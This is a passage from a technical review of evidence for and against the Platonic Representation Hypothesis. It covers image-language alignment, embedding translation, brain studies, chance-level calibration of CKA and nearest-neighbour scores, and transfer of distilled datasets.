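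Herbst and colleagues also report that, with good captions, separately trained image and language models score above 0.3 with each other, which is higher than CLIP's own image and text networks score. An agreement of 0.3 is therefore substantial, though clearly below the 0.5 or so that two models of the same modality reach. On the Wikipedia pairs, about 100 dimensions of each embedding were enough to preserve most of the agreement, although the language models' embeddings have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions.

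*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) points out that noisy captions could hide some of the agreement between image and language models. Measurement error weakens observed correlations. If a true correlation is 0.6 and one of the two measurements has a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.6 × √0.5, or 0.42. Studies of image-language alignment generally don't correct for this. Noise could also create a false trend, because how consistently a language model embeds different captions of the same scene changes with the model's size. A larger model might therefore seem closer to the image models only because its embeddings are less noisy.

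These replies support the trend better than they support fine-grained agreement. Herbst and colleagues used collections of about a thousand pairs, where the score mostly measures agreement on broad categories. Koepke and colleagues found that neither richer captions nor stronger language models produced agreement on finer distinctions.

### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

Text models offer more striking evidence of a shared arrangement. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) introduces vec2vec, a system that learns to turn one text model's embeddings into another's. Its training data never includes the same text embedded by both models, so it has to rely on the overall shape of the two sets of embeddings. Small adapters move each model's embeddings into a common space, and a shared network translates between them.

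Jha and colleagues tested their translation method, vec2vec, by translating embeddings into the space of GTR, a text-embedding model. They then ranked 8,192 candidate texts by how close their GTR embeddings were to each translated embedding. The correct text ranked first 99% of the time, and its average rank was 1.19. Without translation, its average rank was 4,169, about what guessing would give. A standard method for matching two clouds of points produced embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.70 to the correct ones, not far below vec2vec's 0.80, but it almost never ranked the correct text first.

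This is good evidence that some text models arrange their inputs similarly, in considerable detail. It doesn't show that the similarity increases as models become more capable, and it covers only text models, tested on the kind of text used to train the translator. Koepke and colleagues caution that matching images and text without paired examples has so far succeeded only in restricted settings, such as ImageNet-100.

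### World models

Li and colleagues also tracked the representations of their world models, which predict how a scene will change, during training. They built several by adding a six-layer predictor to a frozen image model (four sizes of DINO-v2, the CLIP-like SigLIP, a masked autoencoder (MAE), and a ResNet). They trained the predictors in five simulated environments and compared them with a fixed reference, the predictor for the smallest DINO-v2 after ten passes through the data.

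The predictors for SigLIP and MAE moved closer to the reference in most environments, while the ResNet's predictor stayed far from it. The image models already resembled one another somewhat, but learning to predict the same environment seems to have created some new similarity. After one pass, the predictors were usually less similar to one another than the image models' embeddings were, but their similarity often rose again by the tenth. In several environments, the predictors became more like each other while becoming less like their own image models.

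In the stitching tests, Li and colleagues used a small adapter to join the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. The table shows how often the stitched predictors planned a successful route in two navigation tasks. The last three rows show the success rates of the unmodified predictors.

| First half | Second half | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-v2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
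| SigLIP | DINO-v2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINO-v2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINO-v2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| DINO-v2 | DINO-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| SigLIP | SigLIP | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| MAE | MAE | 0.88 | 0.56 |

Li and colleagues attribute MAE's failures in the Wall task to its weaker planning. That can't be the whole explanation, because MAE's first half achieves a success rate of 0.56 when paired with its own second half, but almost zero when paired with another model's. The first half contains the necessary information, but the adapter could not convert it into a form that the other predictors could use.

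The experiment also supports only a limited kind of convergence. All the predictors had the same design, goal and environment to learn, and the one model that started from a different architecture didn't converge with the others. As training continued up to 50 passes, similarity to the reference sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes levelled off.

### Brains

If capable models approach a representation of the world, and the brain represents the same world, capable models should resemble the brain more than less capable ones do. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, checked this prediction against 25 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, that compared models with fMRI recordings of people reading, listening or watching films. In 22 of them, researchers fitted a linear map from a model's embeddings to brain activity and measured how well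 it predicted the recordings.

Several of the studies found that larger language models predict brain activity better. In one, Antonello and colleagues found that prediction improved with the logarithm of model size. But larger models usually have longer embeddings, which give a linear map more inputs and so let it fit more. Lin and colleagues therefore compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child hears, predicted brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that representations converge steadily as models train on more data.

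López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally, but not uniformly, support the hypothesis. They find the most consistent support in models trained on several modalities, which tend to predict activity in higher brain regions better than models trained on one. Lin and colleagues' control seems more informative about the effect of size than the number of studies that found a trend without that control.

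### Untrained models and different reasoning

Untrained networks also pose a problem for the claim that models themselves converge. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. Across 14 models, the average CKA between pairs was 0.864 with random weights and 0.612 after training. Neighbour overlap also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435. They conclude that training drives models apart, and that much of the similarity researchers report comes from the transformer architecture.

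The average of 0.612 is hard to interpret because the same paper's other averages for trained models are much higher, ranging from 0.83 for easy problems to 0.90 for hard ones and reaching 0.944 in the middle layers. Including late layers, where models agree less, could lower the average to 0.612, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the higher figures are the right comparison, untrained models are about as similar to each other as trained models are.

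Even a real drop in agreement wouldn't refute the hypothesis, which compares more capable models with less capable ones. Two untrained networks probably agree because random layers preserve much of the similarity already present in the text, such as shared words and similar lengths. Training may first replace this similarity with structure particular to each model, and only later make the models more alike. Agreement between the world models followed a similar pattern, dropping and then rising. Huh and colleagues' image experiment can't test this explanation because it included only one untrained network, which left no untrained pair to compare. Agreement between pictures and captions is harder to explain this way, since a picture and its caption share no raw input for random layers to preserve.

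Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so models seem to encode questions similarly but produce answers differently. Herbst and colleagues likewise found that the last layers never gave the highest alignment. This later divergence doesn't clearly contradict the hypothesis, which is about how models represent data rather than how they reason, but it limits what we can infer about two models' behaviour from a high similarity score in their middle layers.

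A more direct challenge is that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). If capable models agree because they represent reality well, one would expect the opposite. The size of the effect varies a great deal by subject, however:

| Problems | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
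| Common sense | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

The average of the four is only +0.02. Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because few methods give the right answer, so successful models must work alike. This fits Huh and colleagues' idea that demanding tasks leave fewer options. However, Usama and Chang offered the explanation after seeing the result and note that it needs an independent test.

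They also argue that models share information about whether their answers are right but don't use it. A probe trained to predict one model's correctness was 66% accurate on another model, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate. Removing the corresponding directions from the embeddings changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a larger test. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the probe had found little shared information to remove.

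### What would the models be converging on?

Co-occurrence statistics are one candidate for the common target. Bangachev and colleagues propose another, the attributes that things have. On their account, a model's embedding of an object X is

f(X) = A · (Z ⊙ M) + η.

Z is a list of ones and zeros recording which attributes X has, and is the same for every model. M gives the strength of each attribute in a particular model, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A assigns each attribute a direction in the model's space, and η is noise. If the directions are nearly at right angles and the noise is small, the inner product of two embeddings depends mainly on the attributes the two objects share.

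Suppose each animal has four attributes, all with strength 0.5:

| Animal | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Tabby cat | animal, cat, furry, striped |
| Siamese cat | animal, cat, furry, blue-eyed |
| Tiger | animal, striped, wild, large |

The tabby shares three attributes with the Siamese, for an inner product of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and two with the tiger, for 0.5. Any model with these strengths will place the tabby closer to the Siamese than to the tiger, whatever directions it uses. If another model gives stripes a strength of 0.72 and the other attributes of striped animals 0.4, the tabby's inner product with the Siamese falls to 0.60 and its inner product with the tiger rises to 0.68, making the tiger its nearest neighbour. Models can share every attribute and still have different nearest neighbours if their strengths differ enough. Small differences in strength are less likely to change nearest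 neighbours than exact distances, which would explain why Gröger and colleagues find agreement mainly on local neighbourhoods.

If models share attributes, embeddings rewritten with sparse autoencoders should agree better across models. Bangachev and colleagues found that they did, most clearly between images and text. Subtracting each model's average embedding, which removes a simple kind of bias, raised agreement for every pair of models. They also compared how text models embed English words. Agreement was higher for common words, and the drop for rarer words was proportional to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. The error in an average of random samples shrinks with sample size at the same rate, so this is what one would expect if models represent common words accurately and have only noisy estimates of rare ones.

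The account explains more of the data than the co-occurrence argument does, and it doesn't require contrastive training. It is less clear whether the shared attributes are properties of the world. A sparse autoencoder finds features that are useful for describing a model's embeddings, and models trained on human photographs and text may share attributes because people find them worth recording. The models in these tests also have at most 4 billion weights, far fewer than the largest language models. *From Plato to Aristotle* describes what two models share by the similarity tests they pass, without naming a target of convergence.

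*The Concept of Representation in ML* doubts that any such comparison could establish what a representation is about. Besides the problem of determining whether a state represents wolves or wolves-or-snow, the paper draws on philosophers who tie a state's content to its function. On one such view, a frog's visual signal represents flies because evolution selected it for catching them. Neural networks have no evolutionary history, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that learning can also give a state its function if the state reliably helps a system succeed. A signal's content then depends on how later parts of the system use it, which a table of similarities between inputs doesn't show.

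Huh and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the joint distribution of observations might itself be the "platonic reality", with no further world state behind it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* also allows a weaker reading, in which models converge on a shared statistical model, and leaves open what the underlying reality is. Experiments can test both versions, and neither needs a theory of mental content. But both give up much of what made the comparison with Plato interesting, since a statistical model of photographs and captions could reproduce the biases of the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions.

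For the stronger claim, *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends studying what representations do in particular tasks, including which parts of a network use them. The joined world models partly do this, because a predictor has to use another model's representation to reach a goal. In the Wall task, this worked with representations from DINO-v2 and SigLIP but not with those from MAE, although MAE's own predictor could plan with them.

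## Does the convergence survive corrections for chance and for the choice of measure?

Much of the evidence for convergence is that similarity scores rise with model size or ability. But larger models tend to have longer embeddings and more layers, and Gröger and colleagues show that both can raise these scores even between models that have nothing in common. After correcting for this, they find that agreement on nearest neighbours still grows with ability, while most of the growth in global scores such as CKA disappears. Two papers from the autumn of 2026 dispute what this difference means.

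### Chance similarity in wide embeddings

Suppose two models give every picture random numbers, independently of each other. Any number from the first model will still correlate slightly with any number from the second, because the sample of pictures is finite. With n pictures, a typical correlation is about 1/√(n − 1), positive or negative. CKA squares these values before adding them up, so they accumulate instead of cancelling out. Let C be the table of covariances between the two models' numbers. If the numbers within each model are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the squared entries of C add up on average to

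‖C‖² = d_A · d_B / (n − 1),

where d_A and d_B are the two models' dimensions. With 768 dimensions each and 1,024 pictures, the sum is 577, although the true covariances are all zero.

CKA divides this sum by the size of each model's own covariance table. The chance level then grows roughly as d/n while d is well below n. For wider embeddings the divisor grows too, and the chance level becomes about d/(n + d). These are the values for 1,024 pictures and two unrelated models of the same width:

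| Dimensions | Chance level of linear CKA | Chance level of mutual k-NN, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 192 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 768 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Mutual k-NN doesn't depend on width because it only compares sets of pictures. If two models are unrelated, a picture's neighbours in each model are a random selection of k from the other n − 1 pictures. The two sets share k²/(n − 1) members on average, and dividing by k gives the chance level of k/(n − 1).

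Width also inflates CKA between models that are similar. In very wide random embeddings, different pictures are almost at right angles, so each has a large inner product only with itself. Both models' tables of inner products are then nearly the same, with large values only on the diagonal. Gröger and colleagues prove that if width grows while the number of pictures stays fixed, the measured CKA can approach 1 even when the true CKA is, for example, 0.25.

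The numbers in real embeddings are correlated, which lowers the chance level. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives its exact value when one model's pictures are shuffled:

average CKA = √(P_A · P_B) / (n − 1), with P = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

Here λᵢ is the variance along the i-th independent direction of a model's space. P is the space's effective dimension, which equals d if all directions vary equally and 1 if a single direction has all the variance. In the earlier example of two cats, a van and a lorry, model A has variances of 1 and 4, and its stretched copy B has 16 and 4. P is 1.47 for both, so the chance level is 1.47/3, or 0.49. The correctly paired models had a CKA of 0.47, slightly below chance, even though they contained exactly the same information.

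### The best of many layer pairs

Huh and colleagues reported the score of the two layers that agreed most, and the highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If the models have L_A and L_B layers, there are M = L_A · L_B pairs, and Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated models

expected maximum ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M),

where μ is the average chance score, σ describes its spread and C is a constant of at most 3. This holds even if the layers are not independent.

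The last term grows slowly with the number of layer pairs because it depends on the square root of a logarithm. It is only 19% larger for a 40-layer and an 80-layer model, which have 3,200 layer pairs, than for a 12-layer and a 24-layer model, which have 288. It is also an upper limit, and the true inflation is smaller if neighbouring layers are nearly copies of each other. However, the two inflations compound because models with more layers are usually wider, so each of their layer pairs also starts from a higher chance level.

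### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues measure the chance level directly instead of deriving a formula for every score. For one pair of embedding spaces, null calibration works as follows:

1. Compute the score s with the correct pairing, so that each picture's embedding in model A meets the same picture's embedding (or its caption's) in model B.
2. Shuffle the order of B's embeddings and compute the score again. Repeat this K times.
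3. Sort the K shuffled scores together with s. The threshold c is the score at position 0.95 × (K + 1), rounded up.
4. Compute the p-value, (1 + the number of shuffled scores at or above s) / (K + 1).
5. Compute the calibrated score, max[ 0, (s − c)/(1 − c) ].

With 500 shuffles, the threshold c is the 476th lowest of 501 scores, and the lowest possible p-value is 1/501, or 0.002. If the threshold is 0.40, a score of 0.50 becomes (0.50 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 0.17, and perfect similarity still gives 1.

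Shuffling breaks the correspondence between the two models' embedding spaces but leaves each space unchanged. The shuffled scores therefore come from spaces with the same number of dimensions, the same internal correlations and the same number of pictures as the real score.

Researchers who report the maximum over layers have to calibrate that maximum. They apply one shuffle to all of B's layers at once, recompute the score for every layer pair and keep the highest. Doing this K times gives K shuffled maxima, which replace the shuffled scores in steps 3 to 5. Calibrating each layer pair first and then taking the maximum isn't enough. In simulations with unrelated models, the score from that method still rose with the number of layers, while the calibrated maximum did not.

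The method limits false positives to 5% if any picture could be swapped with any other. Groups of related pictures, such as ten photographs of one building, violate this condition, so the shuffles must keep each group together.

### Image and language models after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions, pairing each of 17 image models with each of 12 language models (204 pairs). The embeddings had between 0.19 and 8 dimensions per picture, so some were well within the range where chance inflates CKA. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language model's rank in predicting text. Shuffling is slow for Procrustes, so they tested that measure on only 48 pairs, all with DINO-v2 as the image model.

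| Measure | Pairs | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an exponential kernel | 204 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Unbiased CKA | 204 | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Linear CKA, DINO-v2 only | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes, DINO-v2 only | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 10 | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 100 | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 204 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

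(The fourth row appears in their table as the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA for centred embeddings.)

After correction, the trend in the neighbour scores is almost unchanged, but much of the trend in the global scores disappears. Gröger and colleagues conclude that model width and depth caused most of the apparent global convergence. The pattern also held for video models and language models.

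After calibration, all 204 pairs were still significantly more alike than chance, by both global and local measures. Calibration weakened the claim that global similarity grows with ability, but the correlation of 0.45 is well above zero and still gives it some support. However, the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models and are far from independent.

The table of trends leaves out RSA, another global measure, which correlates two lists of distances. RSA could have been a useful check because its chance level stayed near zero at every width in the simulations. A real global trend should therefore be visible in RSA with little correction.

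### The Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis

From these results, Gröger and colleagues propose that networks trained with different goals, data and modalities converge to "shared local neighborhood relationships". They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student Aristotle, whose *Categories* discusses things that exist in relation to others. They see it as refining the Platonic hypothesis. The Aristotelian hypothesis is the weaker claim, because a shared global geometry implies shared neighbours but not the reverse, so every result that supports the Platonic hypothesis also supports the Aristotelian one.

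"Local" here means roughly the nearest 1% of a collection, or 10 pictures out of 1,024. The tests on larger collections found that models agree on broad categories but much less on the finer order within them, so the hypothesis is better supported for general kinds of picture than for the few most similar ones.

Gröger and colleagues add that models agree on which pictures are neighbours but not on how near those neighbours are. As evidence, they used CKA with the kernel exp(−d²/2σ²) and found that at σ = 0.1, which counts only very short distances, calibrated similarity was about zero for most pairs of models.

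This test is less informative than it seems. The embeddings have length 1, so no distance exceeds 2. Two pictures 0.5 apart, which would be fairly close, get a kernel value of exp(−12.5), or about four millionths. The table then contains almost nothing except each picture's similarity to itself, which is the same in every model. That explains why the uncalibrated scores were near 1, and it leaves little information to calibrate. With σ = 0.5, significant similarity appeared.

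### Which pictures are related, and how far apart they are

You and colleagues object that mutual k-NN and CKA differ both in scale and in whether distances matter, so a trend that survives in one and not in the other could be due to either difference. To separate them, they compared four scores:

| | Only which pictures are linked | Also how long the links are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Mutual k-NN | Mutual k-NN weighted by agreement on distance |
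| Global | Overlap of spanning trees | Spanning-tree overlap weighted by agreement on distance |

A minimum spanning tree is global in that it connects every picture. If the pictures form two distant clusters, each picture's nearest neighbours may all be in its own cluster, but the tree must contain a link between the clusters.

You et al. used the same 204 pairs and the same calibration of the maximum. The trees were significantly similar in every pair, and tree overlap rose with model size much as mutual k-NN did. Across the pairs, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. They conclude that models also converge globally, as long as the measure doesn't require distances to match.

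They then lowered the tolerance τ, so that shared links counted less and less if their relative lengths differed between the two models. The trend columns show the average rank correlation between language-model size and the score within model families.

| Tolerance τ | Credit for a 10% difference | Score left: neighbours | Score left: trees | Trend: neighbours | Trend: trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
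| No requirement | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The scores must fall because every shared link counts for less, but the trends need not weaken, since a rank correlation wouldn't change if all the scores shrank by the same factor. The weaker trends are therefore evidence that larger language models match image models' neighbours more consistently than their distances. The trends weaken at both local and global scales, which supports the argument that the use of distances matters more than scale.

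The strictest settings add little to this. Each model has about 10,000 links from pictures to their ten nearest neighbours. If two models share a tenth of them, the total credit at τ = 0.0001 is less than one link, and a score based on so few close matches will be mostly noise. The row for τ = 0.1 is more informative because over a third of the score remains.

At that setting, the trend with image model size is still strong, at 0.71 for neighbours and 0.72 for trees. Larger image models are therefore still more similar to language models even when the measure takes distances into account, but the trend with language model size is much less clear. You and colleagues found the same general weakening when they used cosine similarities instead of distances, when they adjusted distances for the local shape of the data, and when they compared 143 pairs of video and language models.

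### A lattice of criteria

Shi, Han and colleagues argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies reach different conclusions partly because they apply different tests. They define a criterion as a complete rule for accepting two models as alike, including what to compare, how much disagreement to tolerate, which layers to use, and how to prepare and calibrate the data. Criterion A is stronger than criterion B if every pair of models that passes A also passes B.

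Identical distances are at the top of this order, followed by distances that are identical up to a change of scale, which give a CKA of 1, and then by the same ranking of all distances. Below that, the order splits into two branches, one for nearest neighbours and one for spanning trees, and neither determines the other in general. A tree depends on comparisons such as whether the two cats are closer together than the van and the lorry, which no single picture's list of neighbours contains.

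The criteria form a lattice: for any two, there is a weakest criterion that implies both and a strongest criterion that each of them implies. Read strictly, the Platonic hypothesis is about the strongest criterion, at the top of the lattice, while mutual k-NN tests a much weaker one near the bottom.

The lattice shows that one pair of models can pass the test in one study and fail it in another without contradiction, but it doesn't decide which hypothesis is true. Shi and colleagues then examine tree overlap and the calibrated maximum of CKA, the two results that matter most for the global claim.

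If no two distances are equal, a spanning tree always contains the link from each picture to its nearest neighbour. These make up at least half of any tree's links, and about 85% in trees from real language models. Two trees can therefore overlap substantially just because the models agree on nearest neighbours. Across 136 pairs of image and language models, a median of about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. A random selection of links would contain about 85%, so the 88% alone isn't strong evidence that trees add nothing to a comparison of nearest neighbours.

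The remaining links, which join groups of neighbours to one another, are a better test. The models shared 1.6% of them at middle layers and 3.5% at the last layer, compared with 0.1% by chance. Image and language models thus share some structure beyond nearest neighbours. But it isn't clear that this similarity grows with model size. For the BLOOMZ language models, the trend was −0.16 at middle layers and 0.57 at the last layer, with a p-value of 0.23 after correction for multiple tests. Each pair of models shared only about 5 to 11 such links, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate trend.

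### When calibrating a maximum reverses a trend

The second objection to the calibration is that the highest real score may come from one layer, while the threshold comes mostly from another layer with a higher chance level. This can happen because the chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, so it differs from layer to layer. The following invented example compares two layers of a language model with one layer of an image model and uses the highest chance level as the threshold.

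| | Smaller language model | Larger language model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: score (chance level) | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.40 (0.10) |
| Layer 2: score (chance level) | 0.20 (0.10) | 0.35 (0.30) |
| Maximum, calibrated | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Layer 1 alone, calibrated | 0.22 | 0.33 |

Layer 1 of the larger model is more similar to the image model by any standard, but the calibrated maximum falls because layer 2 raises the threshold. Calibrating the maximum is still a valid way to test whether the best layer pair exceeds chance, but it can be a misleading measure of how far the pair exceeds it.

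Mutual k-NN mostly avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer. The contrast Gröger and colleagues found between local and global scores could therefore come partly from calibration affecting the two differently.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, using the same 17 image models. The table shows the average rank correlation between language-model size and the highest CKA over all layer pairs.

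| Language models | Weights | Before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the score. In the Pythia family, the score grew almost four times as fast as that level, and the trend survived. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated CKA at a fixed middle or final layer, the trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

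The explanation is plausible but incomplete. For LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum should have avoided the problem, and Shi and colleagues predicted that it would preserve the trend, but it reversed the trend to −0.88. A mismatch between layers therefore can't be the only cause in that family. Shi and colleagues also predicted a drop for Pythia that didn't occur. With only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, no trend in those families can have a p-value below 1/6.

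Unbiased CKA should help settle the dispute, since its chance level is zero at every layer. Calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in the four families, but in the re-analysis by Gröger and colleagues it lowered the trend from 0.65 to −0.01. One paper measures trends within families and the other across all models, but this doesn't obviously explain so large a gap. With 1,024 pictures, shuffled scores of unbiased CKA have a standard deviation of only 0.0014, so the threshold should be low and calibration should subtract little. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the figure of −0.01 is weak evidence against global convergence.

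### Where the three accounts disagree

| | Gröger and colleagues | You and colleagues | *From Plato to Aristotle* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do neighbours converge? | Yes | Yes | The trend survives calibration but can depend on preprocessing |
| Does structure across the whole space converge? | Little evidence | Yes, in spanning trees | Not established, because trees mostly repeat nearest neighbours |
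| Do distances converge? | Little evidence | Much less than neighbours and trees | Open |
| Why does the trend in CKA shrink? | Calibration removes chance inflation | CKA requires distances to agree | Calibrating a maximum can itself remove a trend |

The answers in the last row are partly compatible. CKA has a high chance level in wide models, it depends on distances, and its calibrated maximum can mix different layers. The dispute is about how much each contributes, and none of the experiments varies all three separately.

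The agreement in the first row is also less secure than it looks, because all three studies prepare the embeddings in the same way. They clip extreme values so that no single number dominates an embedding, then scale each embedding to length 1. When Shi and colleagues repeated the BLOOMZ comparison at middle layers without clipping, the CKA trend changed from 0.70 to −1.00 and the mutual k-NN trend from 0.84 to −0.92.

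Null calibration can't detect this, because the shuffled scores come from the same prepared embeddings as the real one. The trends also rest on small differences. Across the five BLOOMZ models, mutual k-NN ranged only from 0.034 to 0.041 with clipping and from 0.018 to 0.024 without it. Clipping may well be the better choice, since a few extreme values can hide the rest of an embedding, but the result shows that even the local trend can depend on how the embeddings are prepared.

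### Same neighbours, different distances

Gröger and colleagues leave open why models would come to share neighbours but not distances. Shi and colleagues prove that two training goals can have this effect in an idealised setting with a finite number of possible observations. One is InfoNCE, the type of contrastive loss used for CLIP and MoCo-v3, and the other is the spectral contrastive loss. With enough data, both learners recover the same underlying relation between observations. But if the first learner's squared distance between two observations is D, the second's is

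g(D) = 2(1 − exp(−D/2t)),

where t is a temperature that controls how sharply the data favour similar pairs. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 4 become 0.79 and 1.96. The larger was 8 times the smaller and is now only 2.5 times as large. The order of all distances stays the same, so the two learners have identical neighbours and identical spanning trees, yet their CKA stays below 1 however much data they see.

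Simulations of this setting confirmed the result, but the learners needed about 17 billion examples to reliably rank all the distances among eight observations in the same order. However, when Shi and colleagues trained real image networks with the two losses on 500,000 small pictures, all 64 pairs of networks failed the test for agreement even on nearest neighbours.

The explanation doesn't fit the pre-trained image and language models either. If they differed as the theory describes, a single curve could convert one model's distances into the other's. After allowing for a change of scale and a constant shift, the best such curve accounted for a median of about 0.1% or less of the mismatch. Most of the remaining disagreement varied from one pair of pictures to the next, which no single curve can produce.

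## Could distilled datasets test the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?

The disputes over calibration and distances concern scores computed from ordinary pictures and captions. Distilled images offer a different comparison that could in principle show whether models converge, but nobody appears to have measured how transfer changes as models become more capable. Transfer is also an imperfect guide to similarity, because it can be good between two very different embedding spaces and poor between two models that agree on every photograph. The distillation papers don't show this, but it follows from the formulas for Linear Gradient Matching (LGM) and a few invented examples.

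### When distilled images should transfer

Suppose model B's embedding of every possible input is a rotation of model A's, so that φ_B(x) = Qφ_A(x). A probe W on B then gives the same scores as the probe WQ on A, because

Wφ_B(x) = (WQ)φ_A(x).

B's real and synthetic gradients are A's rotated by Q. The rotation doesn't change the angle between them, so B's meta loss with probe W equals A's with probe WQ. If the entries of W come from a normal distribution, WQ is as likely a draw as W. LGM then has the same objective for both models, so the same images are best for both. A nearest-neighbour classifier would make identical predictions on the two models. A trained probe might differ slightly, because Adam sets a separate step size for each weight and a rotation mixes the weights.

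Now suppose B's embeddings are A's after some other invertible linear map M, such as an uneven stretch. LGM roughly matches the differences between class means, and M transforms the real and synthetic differences in the same way, so if they match perfectly in A, they also match perfectly in B. But M can enlarge any error. In the earlier example of two cats and two vehicles, the class means in A are (0, 2) and (0, −2), and B multiplies the first number, darkness, by four. Suppose the distilled cat is at (−0.5, 2) and the distilled vehicle is at (0.5, −2).

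| | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between real and synthetic differences | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy on the four pictures | 100% | 50% |

A tiny error in darkness that is harmless in A becomes as large in B as the real difference between cats and vehicles. Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee high accuracy in B. If cats were slightly darker than vehicles on average, the stretch would exaggerate that difference too, and a classifier based on the class means would rely on it too much.

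Linear differences of this kind can arise from training alone. *From Plato to Aristotle* points out that a network with a linear last layer gives the same outputs if an invertible map changes its embeddings and the last layer undoes the change. Its experiments used linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of training runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA, however large the finite training set. With a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. Real networks may be less sensitive, since all 96 pairs of image networks trained on 250,000 pictures agreed on neighbours even without the penalty.

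Class-mean differences may also be unusually similar across models. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports that directional structure is largely preserved across 44 vision and language encoders after a simple alignment. It separates this structure into a semantic component, which aligns linearly, and a component tied to each model's capabilities, which doesn't. If class-mean differences belong mostly to the semantic component, distilled images could transfer well between models whose spaces differ in many other ways.

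All these arguments assume that the relation between A and B holds for every input, including the distilled images. But A and B can agree on photographs and still disagree on images that no camera would produce. Nanda and colleagues explain that whether a model ignores a change to an image is a causal question about an intervention, which we can't answer with any similarity score computed on a fixed set of photographs. In the earlier example of fur and ears, the two models embedded every photograph identically, yet nothing transferred.

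### Good transfer between different spaces

The opposite failure is just as easy to construct. ImageNet-1k has about 1,300 training photographs per class. Suppose two models both put each class in a tight cluster, far from all the others, but arrange the photographs within each cluster at random. As long as each distilled image falls in the right cluster in both models, transfer is perfect. A photograph's ten nearest neighbours all belong to its own class, but the two models choose them independently. With m photographs per class, the expected mutual k-NN score is k/(m − 1), which depends heavily on how many photographs the researchers include:

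| Photographs per class | Mutual k-NN, k = 10 |
|---|---|
| 11 | 1.00 |
| 51 | 0.20 |
| 101 | 0.10 |
| 1,281 | 0.008 |

With 11 photographs per class, each photograph necessarily has the same neighbours in every model, so the models look identical, but with the full training set they share almost no neighbours. Transfer is perfect in every row because it depends only on the classes. Cazenavette and colleagues don't state how many photographs they used for their mutual k-NN scores, so their correlation could reflect agreement about classes more than agreement about neighbours within classes.

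The clusters don't need the same arrangement either. If B's cat cluster were next to its lorry cluster, a distilled cat that landed among B's cats would still train the probe to recognise cats. If the arrangement did match, CKA would be close to 1, since nearly all the variation would lie between classes. So a distilled dataset could transfer well when CKA is high and the mutual k-NN score is very low, or when both are low.

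Real photographs come close to this case. CLIP and MoCo-v3 have the lowest mutual k-NN score of the six pairs, but Xia and colleagues found that the centroid photographs chosen with CLIP give 74.7% accuracy on MoCo-v3 for ImageNet-100, only 3 points less than those chosen with MoCo-v3 itself. Images distilled from CLIP with LGM give 61.6%.

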